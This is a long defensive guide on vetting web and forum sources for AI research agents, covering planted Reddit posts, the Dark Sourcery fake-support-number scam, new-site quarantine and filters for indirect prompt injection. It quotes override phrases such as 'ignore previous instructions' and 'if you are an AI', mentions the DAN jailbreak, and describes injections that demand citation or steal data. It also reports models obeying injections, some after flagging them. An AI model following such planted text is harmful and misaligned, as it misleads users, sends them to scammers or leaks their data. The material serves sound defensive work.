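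The best of four language models that read the text had an F1 score of a little over 0.7, compared with 0.39 for the list. F1 combines the share of pages caught with the share of flags that are correct. Smaller models often mistook a page that discussed a narrative for one that endorsed it. The human annotators made the same mistake and agreed only moderately with each other, so part of the difficulty lies in the question itself.

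*ReliableRAG* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) assesses the credibility of single statements. Its software breaks each document into triples of subject, relation and object, such as "Google – released – Perspective update", and a model scores each triple's credibility in advance. When a question arrives, the software combines that score with the triple's relevance and builds the answer from the best triples. The method beat existing ones on three sets of questions to which the researchers had added false text. It would help with a good page that contains one false sentence. But the model scores triples largely from what it learned in training, and an invented Google update looks much like a real one. A high score means that a statement is plausible, and competent forgers try to make false statements plausible.

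SourceBench, a 2026 benchmark by Jin, Liu and colleagues, evaluates sources page by page. Seo and colleagues object that rubrics of this kind treat quality as a fixed property of a page, when the same page can suit one question and not another. The objection applies to any stored credibility score. A team can sensibly use a model to label each page's type and flag suspicious pages, but it should not approve a page for citation based on a score that isn't tied to a specific claim.

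### Partisan sites and political balance

Some of the hardest disputes concern politics, where people may reject a source for its errors or for its political side. In September 2026, two NewsGuard analysts reported in Politico on partisan sites, often called "pink slime", that resemble independent local newspapers. Slashdot's *Are AI Chatbots Spreading Misinformation to US Voters?* (2026) quotes the main results. The analysts asked seven chatbots questions based on recent coverage by 12 such sites, six left-leaning and six right-leaning. Of 168 responses, 48.2% cited at least one pink-slime site, and only one response mentioned that a site was partisan.

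The analysts built the questions around subjects those sites had covered, so 48.2% is not the rate for election questions in general. Each chatbot's figure is based on 24 responses, so ChatGPT's 70.8% represents 17 responses and Grok's 29.2% represents seven. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) points out that NewsGuard also has a commercial interest, since it sells a browser extension that displays its ratings inside chatbots.

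Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of responses and right-leaning ones in 11.9%. The analysts caution that the left-leaning sites published far more often, so this gap alone doesn't show that the chatbots are biased. A fair test would compare citations with the number of relevant articles available from each side. Other cases favor right-wing sources. Werdmuller (2026), in *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude*, quotes Washington Post tests of the Ballot Brief, an AI-built election site controlled by one man. ChatGPT cited it in 22% of answers about the election and Copilot in 75%.

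Conservatives also complain, as Fox News has reported, that chatbots rely on left-leaning mainstream media. There is some evidence that the answers lean politically. In a study by the company Forum AI, biased answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini leaned left, and Grok's mostly leaned right, according to The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026). This doesn't show that the sources caused the lean, since a model can also acquire one in training.

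The same study found that 35% of answers on foreign policy cited state-controlled media such as China's Global Times or Russia's RT. Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* counts such a citation as a material flaw, alongside factual errors and partisan lean. But whether the citation is a flaw depends on the claim it supports. Global Times is a reasonable source for the position China's government wants to promote, but a bad source for whether a Chinese ship rammed a Philippine ship.

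The Icelandic service cites party websites only for the party's own position, and the same rule suits openly conservative or progressive magazines. An agent should not cite a site that hides its backers by using a name like a local newspaper's, whichever party benefits. In Alaska's 2026 Senate race, this second rule would have excluded both The Alaska Independent, which Novaknown links to American Independent Media, and The Alaska Navigator, which belongs to the Republican-aligned group One Nation.

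Equal numbers of sources from left and right are a poor target. If one side's sites publish more falsehoods in some period, a fair reviewer will reject more of them, but a biased reviewer could produce the same totals, so the reasons for each rejection matter more. A reviewer can usefully test a decision by imagining the same page, with the same evidence and backers, arguing for the other party. Reviewers are bad at doing this honestly alone, so a second reviewer with different politics can repeat a sample of the decisions without seeing the first verdict.

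## Community posts and newly found sites

A reviewer usually judges a source partly by its publisher's record, but community posts and new sites don't have one. Reddit, a network of discussion forums, hosts comments but does not write them, so its reputation is no evidence of whether a commenter is reliable. A site that appeared last week may be trustworthy, but it has no corrections, ratings or old pages for a reviewer to examine.

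Agents often use community posts. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) asked five research agents 176 questions on subjects such as antivirus software and how to cancel a service. Eight platforms that host user content, including Reddit, YouTube and Wikipedia, supplied 17% to 23% of the pages that three open-source agents retrieved. These platforms made up 12.1% of Gemini Deep Research's citations, but only 0.4% of OpenAI Deep Research's. The researchers chose subjects on which people often consult forums, so the platforms' average share across all questions is probably lower.

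### Whether to block forums altogether

Microsoft warns people who build agents in Copilot Studio that using a forum or social network as a source can lead to nonsensical, irrelevant or inappropriate answers, and that community content raises the risk of rejected answers. The warning covers relevance and tone but not false or planted posts, which are a stronger reason for caution.

A ban on forum posts could exclude the only account of a fault or a workaround. If an update stops a printer from connecting, owners may post a fix the same evening, while the maker may take weeks to acknowledge the problem. *Towards Better Answers* (2024), a study of Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, argued that the site covered practical problems that language models could not yet solve. Models have improved a great deal since then, but their training data cannot include faults that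 appeared after it was collected.

Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov tested the effect of a ban by blocking the eight platforms in one agent, Co-STORM. The average number of pages it retrieved per question fell from 12.5 to 10.2, because it didn't search for replacements. A grading model's average score for the reports fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. They still conclude that blocking makes reports worse, and they caution that the score mostly reflects how well the model writes. The average also doesn't show how the agent did on the occasional question that only a forum could have answered. A team can reasonably block forums on subjects with good official sources, such as tax, and allow selected ones on subjects such as faults in its own products.

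### Votes, author history and moderation

A high vote count shows that readers liked a comment, but readers can vote only for what they see, and they see early comments most. In *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan (2026) put 10,000 questions to Reddit Answers, the platform's own AI search, three times each. The typical comment it selected had a higher score than 91% of the comments in its thread and appeared 1.2 hours after the original post. For the comments it passed over, the figures were 45% and 5.9 hours. A system that favours votes therefore tends to favour early replies. People can also buy votes, and although nobody knows how many fake votes Reddit misses, it removes nearly 2 million a day, according to MediaPost's *Reddit Infiltrated By AI Stealth Marketing In Brand Citation Race* (2026).

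An account's posting history can expose careless advertising. Exame's *Para uma empresa ser citada por uma IA* (2026) retells a case from The Verge in which a Reddit user praised a Honeydew Labs skincare spray. The comment seemed sincere because it gave the exact concentration and admitted that the writer hadn't tried the alternative. But the same account had posted nearly identical praise in other threads, some about unrelated products. A moderator banned the account and began filtering every mention of the brand.

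More careful sellers know about this check. Mint's *Brands Suddenly Care About Reddit. Redditors Don’t Return the Feeling* describes one agency that promises to post from "profiles that moderators recognize as legitimate community members" and another that says clients can get 35 to 100 brand mentions a month for fees starting at $2,500. In *Does Reddit have an astroturfing problem?*, Vijeh analysed 51,129 comments from six subreddits about knives. The 5% of accounts that mentioned brands most often wrote 31% of one brand's mentions in threads about what to buy, compared with the 8% expected by chance. Yet these accounts were 4.5 years old and active in 66 subreddits, the same as a comparison group. The accounts may belong to enthusiasts or to paid promoters, and their age and range of interests don't show which.

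Moderators' notices and corrective replies are often the best evidence in a thread, but an agent may never read them. In the Reddit Answers audit, the odds of selection for a comment marked as coming from a moderator were about a hundredth of those for a comparable comment in the same thread. Direct responses to the original post made up 92% of selected comments, compared with 53% of all comments. A reply such as "this stopped working in March" is therefore likely to be left out while the advice it corrects is included. The audit covers only one product, but the precaution takes little effort. A team that admits a post should store the whole thread with it and give the model any correction alongside the advice. It also has to screen the replies, since any of them could contain an instruction to the agent.

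### Obsolete answers on Stack Overflow

On Stack Overflow, the person who asked a question can mark one answer as accepted. The mark shows that the answer suited that person at the time, and it can remain long after the answer has stopped working. *An Empirical Study of Obsolete Answers on Stack Overflow* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) examined data up to August 2017 and collected 52,177 answers with comments containing words such as "deprecated" or "outdated". Of these, 44.1% were accepted answers. The researchers found no case of an asker moving the mark to another answer after the warning.

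The warning came within 24 hours of posting for 58.4% of the answers, so more than half were probably obsolete when posted. A recent date is therefore weak evidence that an answer is current. The 58.4% figure may be too high, because new answers get the most attention and one that becomes obsolete years later may never get a comment. The word search was also imperfect, since a quarter of the flagged answers in a manually checked sample were not obsolete.

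The researchers then read 669 answers they had confirmed were obsolete. Users had updated 20.5% of them and added a new answer in 6.3% of cases, after an average of 118 days. The comments were more helpful, since 44.8% of the warnings came with a solution. Of the obsolete answers, 63.8% still worked for people with older software, so a reviewer can often keep such an answer and limit it to the version it fits.

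Later research suggests that a stale answer can do harm even when the agent also has good documentation. *LLMs Meet Library Evolution* (2024) tested code-completion models and found that they used outdated functions 70% to 90% of the time when the surrounding code was out of date, compared with 9% to 18% when it was current. Those models are now old, and the test used program code, not forum posts, so the percentages don't carry over directly. But *When LLMs Lag Behind* (2026) points out that supplying the correct documentation doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it, so removing the stale answer is safer than relying on the documentation to correct it.

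### Posts planted for AI tools to find

Companies have begun to write forum posts mainly so that chatbots will repeat them. In 2026 the moderators of r/biohackers, a subreddit about supplements and experimental drugs, banned new posts on hormone replacement therapy and peptides, which are short chains of amino acids that some sellers market without approval as medicines. The moderators blamed companies that sell these treatments for covertly posting to influence AI answers, according to 404 Media's *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*.

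Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov tested how well such posts could work without posting anything on the web. In each test, they altered the search result for a single page before it reached the agent, adding about one sentence that promoted an invented product or company. When one of the three open-source agents received the altered result, its report named the product or company in 38% to 51% of cases, depending on the agent. The rate was 22% to 37% across all runs, including those in which the page never came up.

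The subject made a large difference to how often invented items appeared in reports. An invented roadside assistance service appeared in 45% to 100% of the reports by agents that had received the altered text, but an invented cryptocurrency appeared in at most 30%. In a separate test with 460 questions adapted from supplement forums, one agent's reports named a nonexistent compound in 46 cases (10%).

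All three agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, which is small and old by current standards, and the researchers couldn't test commercial agents without publishing falsehoods. Current models may be harder to fool, but they can still be fooled. Marketplace's *How easy is it to game AI search results?* (2026) mentions a researcher who invented a deodorant brand and got ChatGPT to recommend it over real products.

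Software can't reliably identify planted posts by their style. One common filter looks for text that a language model finds improbable, which works on garbled attacks. Here the planted text was more fluent than ordinary users' comments, so the filter would have removed real comments and kept the advertising. Comparing finished reports also didn't help, because adding the invented product changed a report less than clean reports on the same subject already differed from one another.

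### What a community post may support

Since a reviewer often can't tell whether a post is genuine, the rule should limit the damage if it isn't.

| Claim | Use of a community post |
|---|---|
| A user's experience of a fault or workaround | Cite as that user's report, with the date and product version |
| A product's quality | Cite as one user's opinion, never as evidence that the product is the best |
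| Code or settings | Cite with the version, after a test or a check against current documentation |
| Safety, law or medicine | Use only as a lead to an authoritative source, never as sole support |
| Phone numbers, email addresses, login or payment pages | Take them from the organisation's own page and cite that page |

If a post fits more than one row, the stricter rule applies. For example, a tip on bypassing a heater's overheating switch is a safety claim, even if its author describes it as personal experience.

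The answer must also keep the attribution. An agent may write "two owners said that their printer reconnected after they reinstalled the driver", but not "reinstall the driver to fix the connection". Reddit Answers tends towards the second form. Goyal and colleagues found that words such as "I" and "my" made up 3.3% of the text in the comments it quoted and 0.06% of its answers. The drop doesn't prove that attribution disappeared, since "one owner said" contains no "I", but the system also favoured formal comments that told people what to do over comments that described an experience. A team should therefore check that finished sentences citing a forum identify the claim as a user's report.

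### Dark Sourcery

The rule on contact details matters because of a campaign called Dark Sourcery, which researchers made public in September 2026. Globes' *Israeli experts uncover AI scam as tech giants deny liability* credits the finding to Dan Lasker, Ariel Simon and Naor Haziz. Simon is vice-president of research at Vigilance Security, the company behind the study.

Scammers published posts, PDFs, reviews and imitation support pages containing phone numbers, email addresses and links they controlled. ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews then sometimes presented these details as a company's own. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские эксперты* (2026) gives the example of someone who wants to change a flight and gets the number of a fake call centre. The person who answers offers to help, then asks for card details or charges far more than the airline would. Researchers who rang some of the numbers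 got this kind of response, according to Kurir's *Pitate ChatGPT za pomoć, a on vas može poslati prevarantima*.

Globes reports that thousands of new forged posts appear every day on government and university websites as well as social networks. An allow list that admits every .gov or .edu address would let many of them through. Deleting a post may not be enough, because copies on sites such as archive.org can still supply the false number. Some of the numbers contained emojis or unusual Unicode characters to get past filters, so a checking program has to convert them to plain digits before comparing them.

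The researchers' system detected attacks on 374 brands, including Delta, Lufthansa and Chase. IlSoftware.it's *Dark Sourcery colpisce 374 aziende manipolando le risposte dei chatbot* notes that this is the security company's own figure, not an independent census. It counts the brands scammers targeted, not how often a chatbot gave out a false number. The number of victims is unknown.

Google told the researchers that misleading AI answers fall outside its vulnerability reward programme. OpenAI closed their report because the results were not reproducible, since a model's answers vary between queries. But a false number that appears once in 20 answers will still reach some callers, so an organisation can't assume its AI provider will handle the problem.

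Other researchers have found similar scams. In December 2025 Aurascape, another security company, reported that AI tools gave out fraudulent phone numbers for Emirates and British Airways. Graphika's *Dial F for Fraud* describes false support numbers for Apple Pay, Venmo and Cash App aimed at people trying to report fraud.

As a simple defence, the internal owner can keep a list of contact details copied from each organisation's own website. Software can compare every phone number, email address and login link in a draft answer with that list. If a number isn't on it, the agent can link to the organisation's contact page instead.

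### Quarantine for a new site

By default, an agent should not cite a site that nobody has reviewed, but only some unknown sites deserve a full review. In the AI Overviews that Xu and colleagues collected, about 105 of the hosts cited each day appeared only once. Most were probably not new sites, but a reviewer would not have seen them before. A full review makes sense only when users keep asking something that no admitted source answers, or when a colleague requests the site.

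1. **Gather.** Save snapshots of the home page, the "about" page and the pages the agent would use. Record how the site came up, which claims it is needed for and the results of the registration checks. Name an internal owner for the case.
2. **Compare.** Look for the site on the established pages of the organisation it claims to represent. Search for its distinctive sentences to see whether they come from elsewhere, and check several of its facts against admitted sources. For a shop, compare the prices too, since TechSpot's *PSA* describes cloned retail sites with discounts of up to 80%.
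3. **Wait.** A reasonable period is 30 days for ordinary subjects and 90 days for health, money, law and elections.
4. **Compare again.** Take new snapshots and note what has changed, including the publisher's name, the subjects covered and the rate of publication. Search again for complaints, corrections and independent coverage.
5. **Decide.** Admit the site with limits, reject it, or extend the wait once for a stated reason. If nobody decides by the deadline, the site stays out.

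The waiting periods are a matter of judgement, and a team can adjust them once it has seen how many bad sites it can identify within a month. Waiting helps only because it gives evidence time to build up. A scammer can register a domain and leave it empty for a year before using it, so the waiting period should start when the site first has content to review.

Praise from other new sites shouldn't shorten a new site's wait, since they may all have the same operator. In *A spy's guide to fighting AI-driven propaganda and disinformation*, Vinci cites NewsGuard's count of more than 3.6 million stories from the Pravda network (also known as Portal Kombat) in 2024, or nearly 10,000 a day.

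### When the new site is genuine

Quarantine also blocks genuine official sites when they are new, because they have no history yet. If a health ministry opens a website for an outbreak, people need it most in the first week, but a 90-day wait would keep the agent from citing the best source, possibly until the outbreak was over.

Confirmation from an established official page resolves most of these cases. If the ministry's main website announces the new address, the reviewer can end the quarantine that day. Until then, the agent can cite the announcement. Because the Dark Sourcery scammers placed posts on government domains too, the announcement must come from the ministry itself, such as a press release or an entry in the main menu.

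Some honest publishers have nobody to confirm them. For example, an engineer who starts a blog about heat pumps may know more than any admitted source, but no official page will link to the blog. A reviewer can still admit a page from it after checking the page's measurements or confirming the engineer's record elsewhere. If the reviewer can do neither, the agent can treat the blog like a community post and cite it for what the engineer says happened, but not for whether a repair is safe.

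## Screening for injected instructions, and what keyword filters miss

The heat-pump engineer's blog could pass every earlier check and still contain an indirect prompt injection, such as an instruction for AI systems to recommend one brand. The usual first defence is a keyword filter, which flags any page containing a phrase from a fixed list. The filter needs little enough computation to run on every page, but it flags many harmless pages and misses any instruction whose wording isn't on the list.

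### How a keyword filter works

1. Someone collects phrases from known attacks, such as "ignore previous instructions".
2. They add variants by swapping words, for example "forget" for "ignore" or "commands" for "instructions".
3. Software puts the page's text into a standard form, with single spaces, lower-case letters and ordinary characters in place of HTML codes.
4. The software searches that text for every phrase on the list.
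5. For each match, it saves the phrase, the surrounding text and the position on the page.

A match only makes the page a candidate for review. To find out how many matches are real injections, *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* searched 1.2 billion URLs from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for 3,963 phrases. Its search algorithm looks for all the phrases in one pass, so a long list takes little more computation than a short one. Two reviewers then separated real injections from harmless text, judging near-identical matches together.

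| Position of the match | Matches | Confirmed injections | Share confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| HTTP headers | 5,408 | 5,408 | 100%, by rule |
| Everywhere else | 22,452 | 6,667 | 30% |
| Total | 27,860 | 12,075 | 43% |

An HTTP header is a line of technical information that a server sends ahead of the page. The researchers accepted every header match without further review, because such a phrase is very unlikely to be there for any other reason. The rule is sensible, but it raises the overall rate. Without headers, the share is

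(12,075 − 5,408) ÷ (27,860 − 5,408) = 6,667 ÷ 22,452 ≈ 30%.

If an agent never receives headers, a keyword list similar to the study's would produce about seven false alarms in every ten matches. The study does not report this rate. It is calculated from the study's figures, assuming that the 5,408 header injections the researchers attribute to site operators are all the header matches in Common Crawl.

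Confirmed injections appeared on 9,676 pages, about 8 per million. That is a lower bound, since the search covered only known phrases in text. Rates were lower among the 10,000 most popular domains and rose sharply beyond the top 100,000, though some popular job boards and shops also had higher rates. Site operators had placed 81% of the injections themselves. Another 18% were in material that others supplied, such as job adverts, and only 2% were in users' comments. Common Crawl contains little social media, so the 2% figure does not measure how common injections are in comments on the big platforms.

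The researchers also searched two databases of internet-connected servers, which brought the total to 15,387 injections. 54 templates accounted for 95% of them, and the researchers conclude that defences aimed at those templates could achieve a lot. That holds for injections like these, but a search for known phrases and their close variants was bound to find repetitive wording, so the study can't show how much injected text uses other words.

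### Why harmless pages match

Pages that explain prompt injection contain the same phrases as pages that attempt it. In a scan of Common Crawl published in April 2026, Google searched for phrases such as "if you are an AI". Most of the unfiltered matches were harmless, many of them in research papers, educational blog posts and security articles. The number of false alarms therefore depends on the agent's subject. A keyword filter might raise hardly any for a gardening agent but flag many of the best pages for an agent that answers security questions.

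Careless keyword matching can produce many false positives. *The Substring Trap* describes a scanner that searched 207,391 posts from social networks for AI agents, looking for 56 keywords, and reported matches in 9.87% of posts. One keyword was "DAN", the name of a well-known jailbreak, a prompt meant to make a model drop its restrictions. The scanner looked for those three letters anywhere, so it also matched "redundant", "dance" and "dangerous". That keyword alone produced 7,706 hits, and none was an attack. The rate fell to 1.48% once the scanner matched whole words, and some terms only in capitals.

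About 85% of the original matches were wrong, so reading ten at random would almost certainly have revealed the problem. Eight short words accounted for three-quarters of the original findings. Short words can match inside unrelated longer words, an error that phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" rarely cause. A filter that includes short names should search a copy of the text that keeps its capitals.

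The true share of posts containing injections could be higher than 1.48%, because that figure leaves out any injection that uses none of the 56 keywords. *The Substring Trap* calls the figure an upper bound because it includes posts that merely discuss injection. Only 0.083% of posts matched the phrases it rates most reliable, and nobody has yet checked a sample by hand. Neither rate is an estimate for ordinary websites.

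### What a phrase list can't find

| Content the filter misses | Reason | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrases and new wording | The phrase is not on the list | A model that reads for meaning |
| Other languages | Most lists are in English | Phrases written by speakers of each language the agent reads |
| Words in images | The filter searches only text | Text recognition on any image the agent will receive |
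| Pages served only to AI agents | The filter searched a different version | Fetching the page with the agent's own tool |
| False statements with no instruction | There is no command to find | The checks on factual status and authority |

Translating the keyword list is only a start. Chinese and Japanese don't put spaces between words, so a whole-word rule written for English can miss a phrase in the middle of a sentence.

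Models that read for meaning do better than keyword filters, but disguised and foreign-language text is harder for them too. In *BrowseSafe*, Zhang, Tenenholtz and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 detectors on realistic web pages, some with planted injections. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of injected pages flagged and the share of clean pages passed. Guessing would score 50%. Detectors averaged 84.9% on injections that used blunt, familiar phrases and 74.6% on those that blended in with the page's normal language. Of 11 attack types, injections in languages other than English had the lowest average, 76.0%. Current models may do better than these 2025 ones.

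Pages served only to AI agents are hard to study because an ordinary crawler never receives them. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* reports that about a third of the injections found in ordinary page elements were gone when the pages were reopened in January 2026. Some owners had probably edited their pages, but a site could also have served a different version to the study's automated browser. A reviewer can fetch a page once with the agent's tool and once with a normal browser, then hold the page if the two versions differ in substance.

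False statements with no instruction, such as Thomas Germain's hot-dog ranking, pass every filter of this kind.

### Reading what the agent receives

About 70% of the 15,387 injections were in parts of the server's response that browsers don't display. The last column shows what usually happens when a tool strips a page down to its text.

| Position | Injections | Displayed in a browser? | In the extracted text? |
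|---|---|---|---|
| HTTP headers | 7,887 | No | No |
| Structured data, mostly for search engines | 1,996 | No | Depends on the tool |
| Comments in the code | 675 | No | Usually not |
| Page metadata, such as link-preview text | 221 | No | Depends on the tool |
| Ordinary page elements | 4,608 | Rarely | Usually |

When the researchers reopened the pages, they could see only 236 of the 4,608 injections in ordinary page elements. Styling hid 2,703, most often by making the text nearly the same colour as its background, covering it or positioning it outside the visible area. The rest had gone or were on pages that did not load. The count of hidden text may be slightly too high because the low-contrast test, taken from accessibility guidelines, also catches pale text that many people can read.

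The reviewer should read the exact text that the agent's fetch tool returns and run the keyword filter on it. A reviewer who looks at the page in a browser will miss most injections. Searching the full HTTP response will find them, but the reviewer may spend time on headers that the agent never receives. If the agent also receives search extracts, PDFs or screenshots, the reviewer should inspect those in the same way.

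Text that appears in the extract but not on the screen deserves a closer look, though it is often harmless. Sites include hidden descriptions for blind visitors who use screen readers, and forms contain hidden security codes. Such elements make automatic detectors less accurate. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, average balanced accuracy was 90.2% on pages without harmless look-alikes and 81.2% on pages with three.

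### How often models follow injected text

The same team that searched Common Crawl also tested whether real injections work. It chose 100 pages with different injections and asked 13 models to summarise each page in four formats. People checked every answer from the 5,200 runs.

| Format given to the model | Followed the injection | Failed to give a usable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% |
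| Structured outline of the displayed page | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| HTML | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Full response, including headers | 0.2% | 25.8% |

HTML seems safer partly because many pages were too long for some models, which then produced nothing useful. Excluding those failures, the rate for HTML is 1.1 ÷ 79.7, or about 1.4%, which is still well below the rate for plain text. The researchers' explanation is that a model reading HTML can see that a sentence sits in a hidden element, while in plain text the sentence looks like part of the article.

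The plain-text figure may even be too low. Removing the markup normally removes headers and comments too, so some plain-text inputs may not have contained the injection. The best design is probably one the study didn't test, an extraction tool that discards whatever a browser would hide, so the model gets short text without most of the injections.

Small models followed 8.0% of injections in plain text, compared with 2.4% to 3.4% for the other groups. This matters for research agents that use a small model to summarise pages before a stronger one writes the report. A warning from the model is not enough protection, since in six runs the model pointed out the injection and still followed it. The experiment covered only summaries, so it doesn't show how often an agent with tools would take a harmful action.

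### From a match to a decision

A reviewer has to work out what an injection is for, because many come from people defending their own work. Of the 15,387 injections, some of which had more than one purpose, more than half (8,469) were meant to make the model produce garbage, such as random numbers. There were 4,093 meant to protect personal information or copyrighted work, and 3,096 meant to expose automated visitors. Only 13 were meant to extract secrets.

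The injected instructions most relevant to citation were 541 instances on a single host. They described the page as the authoritative source on its subject and told AI systems to cite it and trust no other. An agent that obeyed would discard better sources. One block list entry for the host would remove all 541, and the instructions are a good reason to reject the site even if no model ever obeys them.

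Google's scan moved from pattern matching to classification by its Gemini model and then to human checks. A team can follow the same order:

1. **Match.** Run the filter on the text the agent receives. Group identical matches, so that a reviewer judges a footer repeated on 500 pages only once.
2. **Classify intent.** Ask a model whether the text belongs to the page's subject or looks out of place, and what it is trying to achieve. The page could influence this model too, so give it no tools and let it return only labels from a fixed set.
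3. **Review.** Have a person read the match in context, find out who put it there and confirm or change the label.
4. **Hold or clear.** Keep the page in quarantine until that person has decided.

| Purpose of the text | Suggested decision |
|---|---|
| Explains or quotes injections | Clear the page, but leave the quoted attacks out of the stored copy unless users need them |
| Asks AI systems not to use the content | Hold the page while the internal owner checks reuse rights and the publisher's terms |
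| Tells AI systems to add useful context | Remove the instruction, then judge the context like any other claim |
| Prank or attempt to produce garbage | Reject the page, or store a cleaned copy if nothing else covers the subject |
| Demands citation, praise or a recommendation | Reject the site if its operator wrote the text |
| Tries to steal data or delete files | Reject the site and tell the security team |

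If a visitor wrote the injected instruction in a comment, the reviewer can exclude the comments and keep the article. Similarly, the reviewer shouldn't exclude an entire job board because one applicant or employer added an instruction.

The filter needs testing. At 8 injected pages per million, a random sample of 1,000 cleared pages would probably contain none, even if the filter missed most injections. A team will learn more by adding harmless test instructions to a private set of pages, in several languages and at different places in the text, and counting how many the filter finds. A cleared page needs another scan when its text changes.

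### Trained filters

A trained filter is a model that has learned from examples to recognise injected text. Zhang and colleagues trained one that flagged 84% of the injected pages in their test, and 98% of its flags were correct. Meta's small PromptGuard-2 models were right about as often when they flagged a page, but found only 21% to 22% of the injections. The Zhang detector performed well on websites it had not seen in training, but its F1 score fell from 0.905 to 0.788 when injections were in unfamiliar positions on the page.

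The 98% would not hold on the open web, because a large share of the test pages contained injections. Zhang and colleagues aimed for a setting that wrongly flags 1% of clean pages. In a million pages with 8 injections, such a detector would find about 7 and raise about 10,000 false alarms. The keyword filter flagged about 17 pages per million, of which 8 contained real injections. This comparison favors the keyword filter, because the 8 include only injections it found. Still, a detector with a 1% false alarm rate suits a small number of pages, such as those waiting for admission. Among 5,000 candidates, it would raise about 50 false alarms, which a team can read.

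Some filters remove the injected instruction and keep the rest of the page. In *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) started with about 19,000 examples that pair an instruction with some text. They inserted an unrelated instruction into the text and trained a small model to return the original text. They also included unaltered examples so the model would learn to leave clean text alone. When DataFilter protected GPT-4o, attacks succeeded about 2% of the time on average, compared with roughly 40% without it. Usefulness on ordinary tasks fell by about 1%.

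DataFilter takes both the user's request and the page as input. An earlier version without the request stopped every attack in one benchmark, but did so by deleting anything that sounded like an instruction. On a page about lawn weeds, that could include "apply in early autumn" and "keep children off the grass". DataFilter is therefore better suited to screening pages when the agent is answering a question than when they are first admitted, because there is no user request at admission.

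DataFilter also writes the cleaned page as new text, so it could drop or change a word that matters. Software should compare the result with the original and accept only deletions. The agent can then cite the original, provided the system keeps it.

Trained filters are much weaker against an attacker who studies them. Wang and colleagues used an attack that adapts to the defence, and it succeeded 83% of the time against DataFilter and 93% to 99% against the other defences they tested.

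### Limiting what the reading agent can do

Because some injections will pass any filter, the agent should have only the tools it needs. Anthropic points out that an attacker can plant instructions in any page, document or advertisement that a browser agent loads, and that the agent can take many actions, including filling in forms and downloading files. An agent that only answers questions needs to search and read, but doesn't need to send email or see private files.

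Wang and colleagues tested a version of this idea called Tool Filter. Before the agent reads any outside content, the model chooses the tools the task requires and loses access to the rest. If a user wants a summary of their email, for example, the agent keeps the tool for reading messages and loses the one for sending them. The filter cut the success rate of the strongest standard attack from 42.5% to 6.4%, but the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed also fell, from 81.4% to 68.0%. Some tasks need a tool that the model can't identify until it has read some of the outside content.

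A question-answering service can avoid much of that drawback because its tasks are predictable. Its developers can choose the tools once and leave the others unconnected, so no text on a page can make the agent use them. They should also restrict which addresses the agent may fetch, because an address can carry private information to whoever runs the site.

WorkOS's *AI agent governance* (2026) argues that an agent's environment matters more than its model. It cites Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6, in which attackers had no success after 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. In an environment with a graphical interface, their success rate was 17.8% on a single attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. WorkOS, which sells access-control software, says only the available actions changed. The tasks and attacks may also have differed, so the comparison supports restricting tools but doesn't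 measure how much the restriction helps.

The software developer Simon Willison (2026) acknowledges that training models to resist injection seems to make attacks much harder, but he still advises against deploying a system in which a successful injection could cause irreversible damage. His advice suits agents that spend money or delete files. For an agent that only writes answers, the remaining harm is a bad answer, and restricting tools does not prevent that. For example, an agent that can only search can still recommend a product because a page contains an instruction to do so.

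### Developers' resistance figures for 2026

Resistance to injection improved quickly during 2026, according to the developers' own tests.

| Model | Test | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's indirect injection test | 3.77% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's indirect injection test | 0.21% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic's browser test, no safeguards | About 31% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic's browser test, no safeguards | 3.7% |
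| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic's browser test, with Auto Mode | 0% |

The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol is from TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. A month later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported that the share of attacks resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. An automated attacker called GPT-Red generates the attacks in this test, and OpenAI also uses the GPT-Red approach in training. The model may therefore do worse against people who attack it in other ways.

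VentureBeat reported the result for Opus 4.8, and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported the figures for Opus 5. Auto Mode scans incoming content and blocks dangerous actions, so the 0% result applies to the model with these protections, not the model alone. It also covers only 129 scenarios. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers who had 15 attempts succeeded against Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8.

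These percentages can't be used to rank developers, because each company chose its own attacks and measure of success. VentureBeat's comparison of models from earlier in 2026 listed no published injection results for Google's Gemini 3 models. To compare models, a team has to run the same attacks on each one, using its own agent and sources. The test should include every smaller model that reads pages before the main one does, since a developer's figure for its best model doesn't cover them.

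## Currency and review triggered by change

A publisher can change a page after a reviewer has approved it. If the approval covers the page's address, the agent will use whatever text appears there next, even if nobody in the organisation has read it. If it covers a stored copy, the agent will keep using the text that the reviewer read, even after the publisher has corrected it. Either way, someone has to keep checking the live page for changes.

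### Live pages and approved snapshots

Many tools in effect approve a web address rather than the text found there. In *i have build an Tariff agent using copilot studio*, a post on Microsoft's support forum, Ghode (2025) asked whether an agent that relied on official tariff websites would pick up new revisions. A Microsoft moderator replied that Copilot Studio automatically re-indexes websites, typically every 24 hours. New text therefore reaches users without a review. This is probably the right choice for tariffs, since last month's rate is more likely to mislead than a new, unreviewed rate from the same official table.

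| | Live page | Approved snapshot |
|---|---|---|
| Text the agent uses | Whatever the address returns | What the reviewer read |
| After the publisher corrects an error | The agent gets the correction | The agent repeats the error until someone replaces the copy |
| After a bad edit or a takeover | The agent gets the bad text | The agent is unaffected |
| Reader who follows the link | Usually sees the same text | May see different text |
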